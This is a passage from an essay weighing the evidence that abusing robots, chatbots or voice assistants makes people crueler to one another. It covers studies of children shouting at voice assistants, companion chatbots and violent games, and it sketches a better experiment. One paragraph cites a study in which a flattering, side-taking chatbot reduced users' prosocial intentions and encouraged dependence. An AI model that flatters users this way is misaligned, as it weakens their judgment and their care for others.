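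People who thought they had worked with an AI were more demanding towards it and showed less warmth. They also gave Taylor lower marks. The standardised difference was small, between 0.21 and 0.24. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had worked with the "AI" would judge Taylor more harshly about 56 or 57 times in a hundred, compared with 50 if there were no difference.

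This is spillover of a kind, but it may not come from mistreatment. Tey and colleagues randomised what people believed about their partner, not how they treated it, and the two groups were about equally polite. It is also unclear whether the AI made anyone harsher, since working with Alex may have made people more generous to the next person. An older experiment makes this more plausible. *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2024) describes how Velez and colleagues had 184 people play a video game with a partner and then exchange credits with a stranger. After playing with a helpful partner, people were kinder to the stranger if they believed the partner was human, and gave less if they believed it was a computer.

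Machines seem to affect people's attitudes toward others even when nobody has mistreated the machines. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants discussed a personal problem with a chatbot over eight rounds. A chatbot that flattered them and took their side made them less inclined to act for others' benefit. Kim and McGill reported in 2023 that people who had watched a robot dance were more willing to condone inhumane treatment of service workers than people who had watched a robot move objects. If these results hold up, a rule against abusing machines would not prevent all of the bad effects machines have on people.

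Longer use does not necessarily have any effect. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day either talking to the companion chatbot Replika or playing word games. Among the 155 who completed the 21 days, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

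That is reassuring about companion chatbots, but it is not evidence against coarsening, because the researchers let people talk to Replika however they liked and didn't ask anyone to abuse it. They also relied on participants' own accounts of their relationships, and someone who has become a little colder may not notice the change.

Guingrich and Graziano found that people who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships, mostly good ones. They suggest that seeing a machine as humanlike allows habits to carry over to people. But they did not randomise how humanlike Replika seemed, and a weaker version of the same pattern appeared among people who had been playing Wordle and crosswords. Some people may simply give high ratings whether they are asked about humanlikeness or relationships.

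### Children and voice assistants

Children might be more susceptible, because they are still learning how to talk to people and are more likely to think that a device has a mind. In their 2024 review, Guingrich and Graziano describe a study of 18 families who used a voice assistant at home for an average of 58 weeks. The researchers interviewed the families, listened to recordings, and concluded that the aggressive tone children used for loud commands often carried over into conversations with family and friends. One parent said their son would start shouting when he felt ignored, because Google responded to that tone. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) also mentions two studies from 2021 that observed carry-over in children.

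This is the sort of mild, thoughtless rudeness we would expect if cruelty spread through habit. But children shouted at their parents before voice assistants existed, and without a comparison group of similar families who had no device, it is hard to know how much of the shouting the device caused. A child may also shout at a device because he already shouts at his brother. And if he has learned that shouting works, he has picked up a bad habit because the device obeyed him, which is different from losing sympathy for something that seems to suffer.

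Guingrich and Graziano contrast this "practice" effect with "relief", in which being rude to a machine makes people less rude to each other. Sweeney raised this possibility as a reason not to ban the abuse of robots. The designer Luria has proposed machines to provide such relief, including a cushion that shakes harder as someone sticks more sharp tools into it. Guingrich and Graziano are sceptical, because research on catharsis suggests that venting anger doesn't reduce aggression and can increase it. That seems a good reason not to recommend abusing robots as therapy. But most of this research is about venting in general, so it is only indirect evidence about how people behave after abusing a machine.

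### Violent video games

Violent video games are the nearest subject with a large body of research. The American Psychological Association reviewed this research in a 2020 resolution, which Flattery quotes, and reported that people who play violent games show more aggressive behaviour, feelings and thoughts, and less empathy, helpfulness and moral engagement. Other researchers, such as Dowsett and Jackson in 2019, found no link with aggression. Nobody has shown conclusively that the games cause serious violence.

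The two sides partly disagree about which effects are important. A critic can say that a slightly higher score for aggression is very different from assault, and that if a game played by millions made people violent, it would have put many people in hospital by now. Flattery replies that no ethics committee would approve an experiment that waited to see whether players assaulted anyone, so the lack of proof is unsurprising. He adds that a link with aggression makes a link with violence somewhat more likely.

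He could have made the stronger reply that games would already do the damage Kant described if they made people slightly less helpful and less sensitive to others' feelings, even if nobody was seriously injured. A tiny effect would hardly justify a law, though it might give a parent reason to choose a different game.

Evidence about games, though, may not apply well to robots. In a shooting game the enemies usually shoot back, the rules require the player to kill them, and he is thinking about winning. Someone who torments a robot dog has no opponent and no score, and may be doing it just to hear the dog whimper. These differences, like the robot's physical presence, suggest that abusing a robot could be better practice for cruelty than playing a game is. Flattery therefore treats the evidence about cruelty to animals as a better guide, but that evidence may overstate the effect of abusing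 robots, since animals really suffer and the people who hurt them know it.

A chatbot falls somewhere in between. It appears on a screen, like a game character, but no game rules require the user to insult it.

### A better test

To test Flattery's first step, researchers could randomly assign people to one of four activities, for half an hour a week over three months:

- hitting and frightening a robot dog that whimpers and cowers;
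- hitting an identical robot dog with the whimpering and cowering switched off;
- playing gently with the robot dog that can whimper;
- doing puzzles, with no robot.

If the people who hit the whimpering robot dog ended up treating others worse than the people who did puzzles, mistreating the robot would be the likely cause. Comparing the first group with the people who hit the silent dog would show whether the signs of pain mattered, or whether hitting anything for three months makes people rougher. The gentle players would show whether kindness carries over too, which the comparison between praise and blame leaves open.

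The researchers should measure conduct towards real people. They could give each participant a staged chance to help a stranger who has hurt her hand, and ask his partner or colleagues, who don't know which group he was in, how patient he has been lately. A test on the last day would pick up a passing mood, so they should repeat it a month later. They should also ask participants whether they think the robot feels anything, because Sweeney expects that mistreating it won't change how people treat each other if they are sure it feels nothing.

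The study would need roughly 300 to 400 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as small as the one Tey and colleagues found. Bernays and colleagues had fewer than 40 emails per group on average, enough to detect only a difference about three times as large. A small study that found no difference would therefore be only weak evidence against the coarsening argument.

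Anyone who thinks the premise is likely to be true has an ethical reason not to run the experiment, because they would expect it to make several hundred people worse over three months. Milder mistreatment would be easier to justify. Researchers could give some families a voice assistant that obeys shouted commands and others one that answers only when the speaker is calm, and record how the children talk to their parents and each other. Nobody would have to tell a child to be rude. If, after a year, the children whose assistants obeyed shouting were no ruder to people than the other children, that would be evidence against the idea that everyday rudeness to machines carries over to people, but it would leave open what happens to someone who enjoys making a robot beg.
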